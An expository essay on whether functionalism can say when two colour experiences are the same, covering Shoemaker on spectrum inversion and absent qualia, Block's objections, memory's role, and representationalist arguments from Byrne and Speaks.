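# Functionalism, memory and the sameness of experience

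## What does it mean for two experiences to be the same?

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causes, its effects and its connections with other mental states. Philosophers developed it mainly in the last third of the twentieth century, and many think it suits beliefs and desires better than sensations. A sensation of colour has causes and effects like any other mental state, but there is also something it is like to have one. When people ask whether two experiences are the same, they usually mean whether what it is like to have them is the same, and philosophers still disagree about whether a functionalist can answer that question.

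Ana, who is choosing paint, holds two turquoise chips from one batch side by side, and they look exactly alike to her. She puts them down, talks to the shop assistant for a minute, picks one up again and finds that it looks as it did before. Then she hands it to her brother Ben, who also has normal colour vision and also calls it turquoise. Ana might say that both chips gave her the same experience, that she had the same experience again after the conversation, and that Ben has now had it too.

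The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* distinguishes numerical identity, which a thing has only to itself, from qualitative identity, which is the sharing of properties and comes in degrees. A poodle and a Great Dane share the properties that go with being a dog, and two poodles share more. By Leibniz's Law, if x is numerically identical to y, then everything true of x is true of y. Ana's first look at the chip came before her conversation and her later look came after it, so they were two separate experiences, and Ben's was a third. "The same experience" can therefore be true of any of these only if it means an experience of the same kind.

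Philosophers put this in terms of types and tokens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates the distinction with the string "1 1 2", which contains three tokens (particular numerals) but only two types. Ana's two looks are two tokens, and the question is whether they belong to one type. The answer depends on the respect in which we compare them, because any two events share something (both of Ana's looks happened in a shop).

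Two experiences are the same, in the sense that matters here, if they have the same phenomenal character, which is what an experience is like for the one who has it. Seeing turquoise and seeing dull brown differ in this way for anyone who sees both. Many authors call the features that make up phenomenal character "qualia", though some mean much more by the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* lists four uses. On the narrowest, qualia are non-physical, impossible to put into words and impossible to be wrong about. A philosopher who denies that there are qualia may be denying only that there are qualia in this narrowest sense. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975) shows how to sort mental states by phenomenal character. For every exact phenomenal character there is a "qualitative state", which a person is in just when they have an experience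 with that character. For example, anyone whose sensation feels exactly as Shoemaker's latest headache felt is in the qualitative state he was in then. Ana and Ben had the same experience, in this sense, if they were in the same qualitative state.

### Three comparisons

When Ana holds the two chips together, she has a single visual experience in which she can compare how they look. After the conversation, she has to compare her present experience with one she remembers. In Ben's case, she has neither his experience nor a memory of it. Shoemaker makes the same distinctions in *Phenomenal Similarity*. On his account, introspection gives people access to likenesses among their own present experiences, and introspection with memory gives them access to likenesses across time, but nobody can introspect a likeness between two people's experiences.

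Introspection cannot compare Ana's experience with Ben's, and Block (1995) explains in *Qualia* why doing so with a brain scanner is less simple than it sounds. Suppose red things set off one pattern of oscillation in V4, a region of the visual cortex involved in colour, and green things set off another. Within Ana's brain, each pattern goes with a different way things look to her, while the rest of her brain stays much the same. Ben's brain differs from hers in many other ways, so the same pattern might do a different job in it. A functionalist can therefore insist that comparisons between people use larger states, which include the tendency to group a thing with blood and fire engines or with grass. Block, a critic of functionalism, concedes that this reply holds against any argument that simply applies a local brain difference found within one person to a comparison between two.

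The comparison across time depends on memory, and psychologists distinguish several memory stores. Iconic memory, made famous by George Sperling's experiments of 1960, is a large-capacity visual store that keeps much of a scene for well under a second after the scene has gone. Working memory holds far less, but keeps a few items available for seconds of thought and report. By the time Ana picks the chip up again, the iconic trace is gone, and she depends on whatever working memory or some longer-lasting store has kept, which may be much less detailed than what she saw. This matters particularly to functionalists, who define experiences by their effects. Detail that never gets beyond iconic memory has few effects, and none on what a person later says, so functionalists have to decide which effects count.

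### What an experience presents, and what carries it

Ana's experience also presents the world as being a certain way, with a small, flat, turquoise thing in her hand. This is its representational content. The internal state that carries the content, presumably some pattern of activity in her brain, is the vehicle. Dretske, in *Experience as Representation*, explains the difference with a story-book. A book can contain a story about dragons without containing any dragons. In the same way, nothing in Ana's head has to be turquoise. A surgeon who looked inside would see only vehicles, not their content.

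Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. Different vehicles can have the same content, just as the same story can appear in print and in braille.

A state also has a functional role, which consists of its causes and effects, including its relations to other mental states. Light from the chip causes Ana's experience, which leads her to believe that the chip is turquoise, to judge that it would suit the kitchen and to say so. Her brain and Ben's differ in their fine wiring, so the vehicles of their experiences probably differ too, but the content and most of the role may well match. Whether the phenomenal character also matches depends on whether it varies with the vehicle, the content or the role, and theories disagree about which.

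### Functionalism and its versions

Pain is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. On this account, something is in pain if and only if it is in a state with that role.

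This looks circular, since the account of pain mentions belief and desire, and an account of those would have to mention other mental states in turn. David Lewis showed in 1972 how to define all the mental terms together, with a technique from the logician Frank Ramsey. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, runs through it with a theory he calls ridiculously simple: pinpricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Put a variable in place of each mental word and state that something fills each place:

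∃x₁ ∃x₂ (pinpricks cause x₁, & x₁ causes x₂ and loud noises, & x₂ causes brow-wrinkling)

On this theory a person is in pain if there are two such states and the person is in x₁. The general form, for a full psychological theory T in which xᵢ is the variable that replaced "pain", is:

y has pain if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [T(x₁, …, xₙ) & y has xᵢ]

The right-hand side now contains no mental words. It describes only a pattern of causes and effects, connected to the world by incoming stimuli and outgoing behaviour. Block compares this to defining a carburettor as whatever mixes petrol and air and sends the mixture on to the ignition chamber. The definition doesn't mention what the carburettor is made of.

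Functionalists disagree about where T should come from. Analytic functionalists build it from common knowledge, because they want to say what words like "pain" mean. Psychofunctionalists take it from experimental psychology, so they can include states that laypeople haven't heard of, such as the decay of a memory trace. A theory built from common knowledge may apply to far too many things, and Block once suggested that the economy of Bolivia might satisfy it. A theory full of laboratory detail may exclude creatures whose minds work roughly but not exactly as human minds do. The choice matters for Ana and her chips because everyone knows that turquoise looks more like blue than like orange, but it takes experiments to find out how well people remember an exact shade, and only a psychofunctionalist can include the results in the definition of an experience.

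Functionalists also disagree about which property the definition picks out. Suppose that in humans the firing of certain nerve fibres, C-fibres in the philosophers' stock example, fills the pain role. Role functionalists identify pain with the higher-level property of being in some state that fills the role. Realiser functionalists identify human pain with the C-fibre firing itself, and treat the role as a description that helps to find it. Both views are claims about numerical identity, since each says which property pain is. If something other than C-fibre firing fills the role in another creature, role functionalists say that the creature shares a mental state with a human in pain, while realiser functionalists grant only that each is in a state that does the same job. Role functionalism therefore gives the more direct answer about Ana and Ben, which is that they share a mental state if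 each is in a state that fills the same role. But it has trouble with causation, because if the nerve firing already explains the wince, it is hard to see what the higher-level property could cause.

Both camps accept that different materials could fill the same role, a claim known as multiple realisability. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of memory, which involves the hippocampus in humans and structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Hilary Putnam used the idea in 1967 to argue against the theory that each kind of mental state is one kind of brain state. He argued that mammals, reptiles and molluscs all seem capable of pain, and that a single physical and chemical state is very unlikely to occur in all of them when they feel it.

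How often the same capacity actually occurs in different kinds of tissue is less certain than it once seemed. Polger describes ferrets whose optic nerves experimenters redirected to the auditory cortex, and which could still see to some extent. Advocates of multiple realisability took this as a clear instance of one capacity in two kinds of tissue. Sceptics answered that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had taken on some of the anatomy of visual cortex, so the capacity may not have been the same, nor the tissue different enough, to support the argument. Their objection concerns what actually happens and does not affect the weaker claim that a different material could fill the role.

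The idea also applies within a single person. Brains change with learning, age and injury, and several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conclude that one person may realise the same mental state in different ways at different times. Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that this might happen in one person even at a single moment. If the way a person realises a state can change over time, even Ana's comparison with her own earlier experience may involve two different vehicles. A functionalist will say that the change of vehicle does not matter as long as the role stays the same.

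### Having an experience, and having this one

Whether a system has any experience at all is a different question from which experience it has. Brain researchers make the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* calls the first topic generic consciousness and the second specific consciousness. Mehta and Mashour (2013), in *General and specific consciousness*, take it as widely agreed that a complete theory must explain both. In the paint shop, the question is whether Ben's experience is like Ana's, since nobody doubts that he is having one.

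Functionalists have a fairly good argument that a state with the same role as a felt state must itself feel like something. Shoemaker pointed out in 1975 that pain tends to produce beliefs about how one feels. A state with the same role as pain would produce those beliefs too, along with all the usual behaviour. If such a state could lack phenomenal character, neither watching other people nor introspecting could show that anyone's states had any. Shoemaker found this consequence absurd and so rejected the possibility. The argument assumes that people can know about a feature of their minds only if it makes a causal difference, and someone who thinks people know their own pains more directly will reject that assumption. Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only that the state has some phenomenal character or other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

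The form of the definition makes it hard to specify which experience someone is having. Suppose T contains only these claims about colour: ripe tomatoes cause x₁, oranges cause x₂, lemons cause x₃, and people judge that x₂ lies between the other two. Ana's experiences fit T. Now imagine someone in whom tomatoes cause the experience that lemons cause in Ana, and lemons cause the one that tomatoes cause in her. This person still judges that the experience caused by oranges lies between the other two, so every clause of T is still true, and the definition assigns both people the same three states. Philosophers call the full-scale version of this case spectrum inversion. A richer T might rule out the swap if the pattern of human colour experience is asymmetrical enough that a swap would change it somewhere. If the pattern is symmetrical, more detail of the same sort will not help, because a theory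 that mentions only causes and effects describes the places in a pattern but not what occupies them.

The difficulty is mildest when a difference between two experiences has effects of its own. If one of Ana's two chips had looked greener, she could have pointed to it. When a minute's conversation separates the two experiences, she can notice a difference only if her memory is good enough. Ana's and Ben's experiences do not occur in a single mind that could judge them alike, so a functionalist who wants to define likeness by such judgements has none to use in their case.

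## Can likeness between experiences be defined by its effects?

Block and Fodor's *What Psychological States Are Not* (1972) attacks a version of functionalism that matches each mental state with one state of an abstract computing machine. Most of their arguments apply only to that version, but one applies to functionalism in general. They found it reasonable to think that nothing is a pain unless it feels like one, whatever its connections with stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. If two people could have states with the same connections but different feels, functionalists would be classing different kinds of state as one.

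Block and Fodor left functionalists two replies. Perhaps the laws of nature ensure that whatever changes how a state feels also changes what it does, so two people whose states function alike never differ in how those states feel. Or perhaps psychologists should ignore differences in feel that make no difference to function, and accept that pain feels quite different to different people. Block and Fodor had some sympathy with the second reply, but worried that if it doesn't matter how a pain feels, it may not matter whether it feels like anything. A functionalist might then have to say that someone who feels nothing at all is in pain.

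Shoemaker wrote *Functionalism and Qualia* in response, and he relied on neither reply. He argued that appealing to the laws of nature is too weak, because a true identity holds in every possible situation. If a functional state could even logically occur without pain, the two are different states. Ignoring differences in feel might be acceptable for pain, but it makes no sense for qualitative states, which we sort only by how they feel. So he granted that the same role might go with different feels in different people, and tried to show that functionalists can still say what it is for two experiences to feel alike.

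### Inversion between people and within one person

Shoemaker moved the discussion from pain to colour, where it is easier to imagine the feel and the role coming apart. Spectrum inversion requires a way of pairing each shade with another, its "inverse", so that one person sees each shade as the other person sees its inverse. He set four conditions on the pairing:

1. Every shade has a partner, including muddy and washed-out ones.
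2. At least some shades have a partner other than themselves.
3. Judgements of comparative likeness stay the same. If a, b and c go to d, e and f, then whatever a normally sighted person judges about how like a is to b and to c, the same person judges about how like d is to e and to f.
4. Impressions of purity stay the same. Orange seems to have red in it, so the partner of orange must seem to have the partner of red in it.

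Whether human colours allow such a pairing is a factual question, and Shoemaker accepted that they might not. He needed only the claim that some creature's colours might. Shades of grey already meet the conditions if black swaps with white and dark grey with light grey, and anyone who has watched a black-and-white film knows roughly what it would be like to see only those shades.

Suppose Ana and Ben have had inverted spectra relative to each other since birth. Neither can introspect the difference, and they behave just as they would if their experiences matched. If Ana's own spectrum inverted overnight, however, she would notice that the turquoise chip now looked the way some reddish shade looked yesterday, and she would say so. Even an animal could give evidence of such a change. If it had learned to respond to one colour for food, it might start responding to the inverse colour and show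 surprise when no food came.

Shoemaker answered the possible suspicion that Ana had merely muddled her colour words with the story of George, whose spectrum inverts in three steps. Divide the spectrum into six equal segments, A to F. George first reports that the two end segments, A and F, have swapped places and that each has been reversed. His behaviour supports his report. He now easily tells apart shades on either side of the border between A and B that he used to find hard to separate, and he confuses some shades from the lower edges of A and E, which nobody else does. A muddle over words would not have these effects. Later B and E change in the same way, and then C and D, with similar evidence each time. After the third step, George's judgements of likeness again agree with everyone else's and with his own from before the first step. But each colour now looks to him as its inverse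 once did, and the evidence for the three partial changes together supports a complete inversion.

By then George differs from the man he was at the start only in his memory. Block discusses a version of the case that removes this difference too. A person with normal vision receives devices that invert the colours, and gradually adapts until the usual colour words come naturally, while still remembering how tomatoes used to look. The person then gets amnesia about the time before the devices, and ends up with much the same functional organisation as at the beginning but arguably the opposite experiences. Critics have disputed different steps in this description. Georges Rey disputed the claim about adaptation, Daniel Dennett disputed both that claim and the one about the devices' initial effect, and Stephen White disputed the stage after the amnesia. Block thinks the adaptation is the weakest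 point, because a functionalist can doubt that red things would keep looking the same while all the person's responses to them were changing.

In *Phenomenal Similarity*, Shoemaker argues that people take inversion between two people seriously mainly because they can imagine it happening to themselves, in which case they would notice it through introspection and memory. If nobody could detect even their own inversion, he argues, there would be no reason to believe that inversion is possible at all. He concludes that differences in phenomenal character must have effects when one mind has access to both experiences, and he uses those effects to define likeness.

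### A definition without a circle

When two of Ana's experiences are alike, their likeness tends to make her believe that the objects she is looking at are alike and act accordingly, perhaps by using either chip to order the paint. She can also become aware that the experiences themselves are alike, and say so if asked.

It is tempting for a functionalist to define likeness by the awareness, so that experiences are alike if they tend to make their owner believe that they are alike. But that definition is circular. Nobody could understand what the belief is about without already knowing what it is for experiences to be alike, which is what the definition was meant to explain. Shoemaker used the beliefs about objects instead. His proposal comes to this:

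Qualitative similarity is the relation between experiences that, when one person consciously has them together, tends to make that person believe the things perceived are alike.

Qualitative difference is the relation between experiences that tends to produce beliefs that things differ. Likeness between Ana's two experiences means whatever relation between them leads her to believe the chips are the same colour. This definition avoids the circle because her belief is about the chips, not her experiences.

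The definition could still be circular. If two chips' being alike in colour consists only in their giving people similar experiences, then Ana's belief about the chips is about experiences after all. Shoemaker's *Phenomenal Similarity* contains an answer, because it connects likeness among things with induction. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. A green emerald examined before the date and a blue one examined after it are both grue, but that doesn't make them alike. According to Shoemaker, genuine likeness consists in sharing properties that support predictions from examined cases to new ones, and such properties contribute to what a thing can cause.

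The same article draws on W. V. Quine, who pointed out that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without an innate sense of which things are alike, it could not learn. So a likeness between perceptions can guide behaviour in a creature that has no beliefs about its own experiences. Colour remains a hard case for this account because two surfaces can look exactly alike and reflect light in quite different ways. A functionalist has to find some likeness between the surfaces other than how they look, or accept that people's beliefs about colour likeness are often false.

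The word "tends" is also needed, because experiences have their usual effect only when the person's other beliefs don't interfere. If the shop assistant has warned Ana that the lamp makes blue things look green, she may believe that two chips match although they look different. Functionalists face the same complication with every mental state, and Shoemaker claimed only that likeness is no harder to define than belief or desire. His suggestion, which he admitted was sketchy, also fits perception better than sensation. He thought that extending it to pain might require treating pains as perceptions of bodily damage.

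Most people would say they know by introspection that their experiences are alike, whatever they believe about the objects. Shoemaker thought that, for creatures with human concepts, this awareness is an inevitable by-product of awareness of likenesses among things. He thought someone could defend this claim, but he did not try to. Until someone does, a critic can accept that likeness between experiences produces both the introspective awareness and the belief that the objects are alike, and ask why the belief should define likeness.

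### Defining the class and leaving its members unnamed

If the definition works, a functionalist can say when two of Ana's experiences belong to the same qualitative state, namely when they are exactly alike. In that sense, functionalists can define the class of qualitative states. They still can't define any particular state in that class, because in someone with an inverted spectrum, a different state plays the role that Ana's turquoise state plays in her.

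Shoemaker agreed that people could name a particular qualitative state by pointing to it. He imagined using a phrase for whichever state blue things produced in him in April 1974. If his spectrum had inverted the next day, blue things would have begun to produce a different state, but the name would still have referred to the old one. No description of causes and effects could have the same meaning as that name. Someone could define the name by ruling out every other colour state, but this would require names for all the others, and defining every name this way would be circular.

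That may look like a serious gap, since an account of seeing blue presumably has to mention the experience involved. Shoemaker's answer was that the account can mention it without naming it. On his analysis, someone sees a thing to be blue if the following holds. The person has a range of qualitative states that things of different colours produce under standard conditions, and the likenesses among the states match the likenesses among the colours. The person is now in whichever of those states goes with blue, is in it because of something blue, and for these reasons believes that something blue is there. The order of the quantifiers is what makes this compatible with inversion. The account requires

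∀S ∀t ∃q (blue things standardly put person S in state q at time t)

which allows q to vary from person to person and from time to time. It does not require

∃q ∀S ∀t (blue things standardly put person S in state q at time t)

which would mean that blue looks the same to everyone at every time. Ana and a person with inverted colours both see blue on this account, and the account is silent on whether they do so by way of the same qualitative state.

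Beliefs about one's own experiences divide in a similar way. Ana's belief that she is in this very state, where "this" picks out a particular phenomenal character, resists functional definition because the state itself does. Her belief that she is in some state with a definite feel doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't refer to a particular state. Shoemaker's argument about states that feel like nothing relies on beliefs of this second kind.

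### How far memory carries the definition

Shoemaker's definition applies to experiences that can together affect one person's beliefs. He called such experiences "co-conscious", meaning that they are conscious to one person at the same time. He counted an experience as conscious both while someone is having it and when they correctly remember it. When Ana picks up the chip after talking to the assistant, her memory of how it looked and her present experience together lead her to believe that its colour has not changed. If remembered experiences did not count, the definition would cover only what she can see at once, and Shoemaker could not have used it to describe an inversion within one life.

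The word "correctly" raises a difficulty, because a memory of an experience is correct only if it presents the experience as it was, and we can't say what that requires without some idea of which experiences are the same in phenomenal character. A functionalist can't solve this by counting a memory as correct when the beliefs it produces about objects are true. That test would work well enough in everyday life, but it fails in the case of inversion, where Ana's memory of yesterday's chip is supposed to be perfectly good and yet leads her to believe, falsely, that someone has repainted it. The correctness of memory therefore needs its own explanation, which *Functionalism and Qualia* does not give.

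People also don't remember every experience well enough to compare it with others. Suppose Ana saw one shade of green on Monday and a very slightly different one on Friday, and remembers neither well enough to put them in order. One way to apply the definition to her is the strict functionalist's, who could hold that likeness consists in effects on belief, so two experiences are neither alike nor different if memory is too poor for them to have such effects. But then forgetting something on Saturday could remove a fact about how Monday's experience compared with Friday's, which is hard to accept.

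More plausibly, the effects identify a relation that can hold even where the effects are missing. One stone can be heavier than another even if nobody ever puts them on a balance, although a balance is a good way to explain what "heavier" means. On this reading of the definition, Monday's and Friday's experiences can differ even though Ana will never know it. The essay *Hidden Qualia* makes the related point that people must acquire the idea of qualia from ones they can attend to and remember, but that not all qualia need be like that.

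The drawback of this reading is that it gives the likeness a nature apart from the effects that identify it. David Chalmers, replying to Shoemaker in *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, holds that likeness between experiences depends only on their intrinsic properties and therefore has no functional definition. Functionalists can stop short of this and say that some relation among Ana's brain states plays the role of likeness in her, and that the same relation holds between Monday's state and Friday's. But they are then extending a fact about Ana's brain to the forgotten cases, which helps only if her brain still works in much the same way on Friday as it did on Monday.

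Ana and Ben share no memories, and the relation that plays the part of likeness in her brain may differ from the one in his. Shoemaker recognised that he had designed his account for the experiences of a single person. He suggested that comparing two people's experiences would make sense if they could fuse into one person who remembered both of their earlier lives. That person could recall how turquoise looked to Ana and to Ben, and could say whether the two experiences were alike.

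He didn't argue that fusion is possible, and even if it is, its result may be weak evidence. A surgeon would have to connect Ben's stored memories to the rest of the fused brain, and there might be more than one way to do it. If the fused person would report a match with one set of connections and an inversion with another, deciding which set was right would raise the question about Ana and Ben again. Dennett made much the same objection in 1988 about an imaginary cable that feeds one person's visual experience into another person's brain and gives opposite results depending on which way the plug is inserted.

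### Could a state do everything pain does and feel like nothing?

All of this assumes that the states in question feel like something. If a state could have the whole functional role of an experience without any phenomenal character, a relation among such states could satisfy Shoemaker's definition by leading a creature to believe that things are alike, even though there was no likeness of feeling. Philosophers call this the possibility of absent qualia, and they call a person's functional duplicate a "zombie" if none of its states has phenomenal character.

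Shoemaker rejected the possibility of absent qualia because, as his argument about pain and belief implies, neither behaviour nor introspection could ever reveal that the feel was missing. A brain scan might show that the supposed zombie's physical state differed from ours, but not that it lacked the feel. To conclude that, we would first need a reason to think that our own physical state is the kind that feels like something, and our only reasons are of a sort the zombie also has. The argument depends on the claim that if absent qualia were possible, phenomenal character would make no causal difference, so nobody could know about it even in their own case.

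In *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, Block (1980) accepted that people know how their pains feel and that they can know only about what makes a causal difference. He denied that the possibility of absent qualia would make phenomenal character causally idle. To show why, he described a body that looks like yours from the outside but has a little man at a console inside its hollow head. A table of instructions on one wall describes your functional organisation, and a blackboard shows the number of your present state. The man looks at a bank of lights fed by the sense organs, finds the matching entry in the table, presses the buttons it prescribes and writes the number of the next state on the blackboard. The body behaves just as you would. When you have a headache and call for aspirin, the body calls for it too, but the man has no headache, and it is hard to see why the body should have one.

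Block used this case to show what would follow if the body felt nothing. It would have what he called ersatz pain, a state that plays the role of pain but doesn't feel like anything. Your own pain might still have its effects because of the way it feels. He didn't offer the case as proof that absent qualia are possible. Intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate, he wrote, and the body seems to lack thoughts as much as feelings.

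He compared the case with a hydraulic computer. An electrical machine could go through the same steps without any fluid, but nobody would infer that the fluid plays no part in running the hydraulic one. Shoemaker had in effect treated phenomenal character like the colour of the wires inside a sealed computer, which could be different or absent without affecting how the computer runs.

Block traced the mistake to an ambiguity in the claim that a feature of a state is independent of the state's causal powers. The claim might mean that the same state could lose the feature and keep all its effects. Phenomenal character would then contribute nothing to those effects, and a person could not know about it. Or the claim might mean only that a different state could have the same effects without the feature. Absent qualia require only this second possibility, which is also enough to refute functionalism.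 If the hollow-headed body is in the functional state that functionalists identify with pain but is not in pain, the identification is false. The distinction disappears if mental states are functional states, but Shoemaker could not assume that in an argument meant to defend functionalism.

Block is right that what a feature does in the systems that have it doesn't depend on what other systems could do without it. Some functionalists dispute his example instead. *Functionalism's response to the problem of absent qualia* (1996) argues that believers in absent qualia take too simple a view of functional analysis, which can go below the level of thought. The little man in the hollow head reproduces the steps in a table, but a more detailed theory might include processes in a human head that have no match in the hollow one. Block would reply that a theory detailed enough to include human physiology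 excludes too many other creatures that plainly have minds.

In *Absent Qualia Are Impossible* (1981), Shoemaker kept his position and took the dispute to be about whether functionalism can succeed as a general philosophy of mind. The hydraulic computer example does not affect one part of his original argument. If the hydraulic machine and its electrical twin both print "I contain fluid", the message is true only of the hydraulic machine, where fluid causes it. But someone who had only the message could not tell which machine had printed it. If introspection gives people only beliefs about how they feel, they likewise cannot tell whether their pains are genuine or ersatz.

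Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, builds her reconstruction of Shoemaker's argument around this worry: if ersatz states are possible, we do not know whether our own states have phenomenal character, but we do know, so ersatz states are impossible. One could reply that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, whatever is true of zombies. Macpherson finds this unsatisfying because it would let people say only that they know about their feelings if certain conditions hold, and she thinks they know about them unconditionally. She instead denies that people and zombies have the same evidence, since someone in pain has the pain itself as evidence, while a zombie has only the belief that it is in pain.

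In support, Macpherson cites Anton's syndrome, in which blind people claim that they can see, as a real case of introspection going wrong. The syndrome is good evidence that someone can believe they are having an experience when they aren't, but it is weaker evidence for zombies, because people with the syndrome cannot find their way around furniture and so lack most of the functions of vision. She concludes that Shoemaker is right about some kinds of zombie and wrong about others.

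After Block's reply, Shoemaker's argument is better understood as a challenge than as a proof. Anyone who thinks absent qualia are possible needs to explain how people know that they are not zombies, and accounts like Macpherson's are at least available. Block also held that Shoemaker's treatment of inversion fails if absent qualia are possible. That seems correct for the treatment Shoemaker intended, because he wanted to define likeness of feeling entirely by its role, and a zombie's states could then satisfy the definition. A more modest version avoids the problem by stipulating that the relation must hold between states that feel like something. This version explains what it is for two of one person's experiences to feel alike but leaves open what makes any state an experience, so someone who rejects functionalism about pain could accept it.

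## Do experiences that represent the same thing feel the same?

Ana and Ben share no memories, but their experiences can have the same content. Both present the chip as small, flat and turquoise. If every experience that presents a thing in exactly that way must also feel the same, then Ana and Ben have had the same experience, and we can know this without fusing their brains. Representationalism, often called intentionalism, is the view that experiences with the same content must feel the same. It appeals to functionalists because they hope to explain content by causes and effects. Perhaps a state represents turquoise because turquoise things normally cause it. How an experience feels (its phenomenal character) would then depend on its content, and its content on its function.

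Speaks (2006), in *Byrne on intentionalism*, writes the basic claim like this, where e and e* are any two experiences:

□(e and e* have the same content → e and e* have the same phenomenal character)

The box means "necessarily", so the claim covers every possible pair of experiences, including pairs that nobody has ever had. In other words, two experiences cannot differ in phenomenal character unless they differ in content. The claim leaves open whether two experiences that differ in content could feel the same. Michael Tye, one of the view's main defenders, makes the stronger claim that phenomenal character is identical to a certain sort of content. Speaks mentions a quick objection to treating the two as identical, which is that a belief can apparently have the same content as an experience without feeling like one. For example, Ana can believe that the chip is turquoise with her eyes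 shut.

### Which experiences the claim compares

Representationalists disagree about how widely the claim applies. The cautious version applies only to experiences within one sense, such as two visual experiences. The bolder version also applies across senses, so it covers seeing that a ball is round and feeling that it is round. If remembering counts as a kind of experience, the bolder version also covers seeing a chip and remembering it. Tye and Dretske accept the bolder version, while William Lycan accepts only the cautious one.

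The claim that experiences representing the same thing feel the same can also be limited to certain times or people. In *Varieties of intentionalism*, Speaks (2009) distinguishes three versions. The weakest covers one person's experiences within a short interval, the next covers any two experiences in one person's life, and the strongest covers any two experiences, whoever has them. Only the strongest applies to Ana and Ben, and an argument for the weakest does not automatically support the other two.

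### Why content needs a job to do

Much of what the brain represents never reaches experience. For example, early stages of vision register small differences in light across Ana's retina that she isn't aware of. If content were enough for phenomenal character, these states would feel like something too. Tye therefore added a functional condition in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995). The content has to be "poised", which means that the state carrying it is ready to affect beliefs and desires directly. Dretske's *Naturalizing the Mind*, from the same year, similarly requires experiences to belong to a system whose function is to supply information for forming beliefs and guiding action. Ana can see the edge of the shop counter without forming a belief about it, as long as the information is there for her to use.

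On this account, function helps determine whether a representation is conscious at all, and content determines which experience it is. A less strict representationalist could let function help determine the second as well. *The Consequences of Intentionalism* distinguishes these views by whether "intentionality" means only the way an experience represents the world, or that together with parts of its functional role. It illustrates the difference with seeing and visual imagining. If Ana pictures a turquoise chip, her mental image may represent much the same thing as her earlier experience, but it will not lead her to reach out for the chip. Someone who counts that functional difference as part of intentionality can allow that the two feel different even if they have the same content.

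### Byrne's argument from noticing

Alex Byrne's *Intentionalism Defended* (2001) contains the best-known general argument for representationalism. It begins with one person who has two experiences in a row. Speaks (2009), in *Arguments for intentionalism*, gives it in a slightly simplified form:

1. If someone with no cognitive shortcomings, and in particular with a perfect memory, has two consecutive experiences that differ in phenomenal character, that person will notice the difference.
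2. If someone is aware of a difference in phenomenal character between two experiences, then things seem different to that person in the two experiences, and so the experiences differ in content.
3. So if such a person has two consecutive experiences that differ in phenomenal character, the experiences differ in content.

Byrne then extends the conclusion to ordinary people by assuming that an ideal person could have any pair of experiences that an ordinary person could have. He extends it to experiences had by two different people with a principle of recombination, which says roughly that experiences that can occur in separate lives could also occur one after the other in a single life.

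The second premise depends on the transparency of experience. If someone asks Ana to concentrate on what it is like to see turquoise, she looks harder at the chip. Gilbert Harman made the same point in 1990 with the example of a woman looking at a tree. When she tries to attend to features of her experience, she finds only features of the tree and its surroundings. If people learn about their experiences only by attending to how the world appears, any difference they find between two experiences will be a difference in how the world appears.

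Gottlieb (2018), in *Consciousness and the limits of memory*, reports Lycan's objection that Byrne uses "seems" in two senses. If two experiences differ in phenomenal character, things must seem different in the sense that having one experience is different from having the other. Showing that the experiences present the world as different requires a further argument. When Ana takes off her glasses, for example, the edges of the chip look blurred, but she has no impression that the chip has become fuzzy. A representationalist can answer that her experience now carries less definite information about where the edges are. That is a good answer for blur, but representationalists need a new one for each awkward case, and transparency was supposed to settle them all together. Some philosophers reject the connection between looks and content altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's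 *Supplement to Consciousness and Intentionality* describes the argument that no use of "looks" picks out a content peculiar to a visual experience, and gives "she looks like her sister" as a use that clearly doesn't.

The first premise would be false of ordinary people. In *Colour Inversion Problems for Representationalism*, Macpherson (2005) describes experiments in which people often miss a change in a scene if it coincides with a blink or a flicker, or if an object's colour changes slowly. Byrne avoids such counterexamples by giving his subject a perfect memory. Unlike Shoemaker, he is not trying to define sameness of phenomenal character, so he can take the idea of a perfect memory for granted.

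Byrne's argument runs into trouble when it returns from the ideal person to Ana. Giving Ana a perfect memory would change the effects of her experiences. Each would leave a lasting record, and she could recognise an exact shade a week later. A functionalist who thinks that an experience's effects help to determine its phenomenal character cannot simply assume, as Byrne does, that her experiences would feel the same as before. This is a substantial assumption about how experience and memory are related, and this version of functionalism gives a reason to doubt it. The assumption is natural if memory only stores what has already been experienced, which is probably how most people think of memory.

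### From one person to two

Speaks also offers a shorter argument from transparency. It holds that any difference in phenomenal character can be introspected, and that any difference that can be introspected is a difference in what the experiences represent, so any difference in phenomenal character is a difference in content. He points out that the first premise is much less secure for experiences separated by years, and that when the experiences belong to two people, nobody can introspect both. Some philosophers doubt that comparing phenomenal character between people makes sense. Speaks (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of phenomenal character*, follows Shoemaker and Robert Stalnaker in calling this the Frege-Schlick view. It accepts that experiences have phenomenal character but denies that it can be compared from one person to another.

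If the comparison does make sense, someone could take a middle position, on which content fixes phenomenal character within one person but not between people. Ana and Ben could then have inverted spectra while both correctly see the chip as turquoise. *An argument for the impossibility of spectrum inversion without difference in representation* (Speaks 2009) concludes that this position is unstable.

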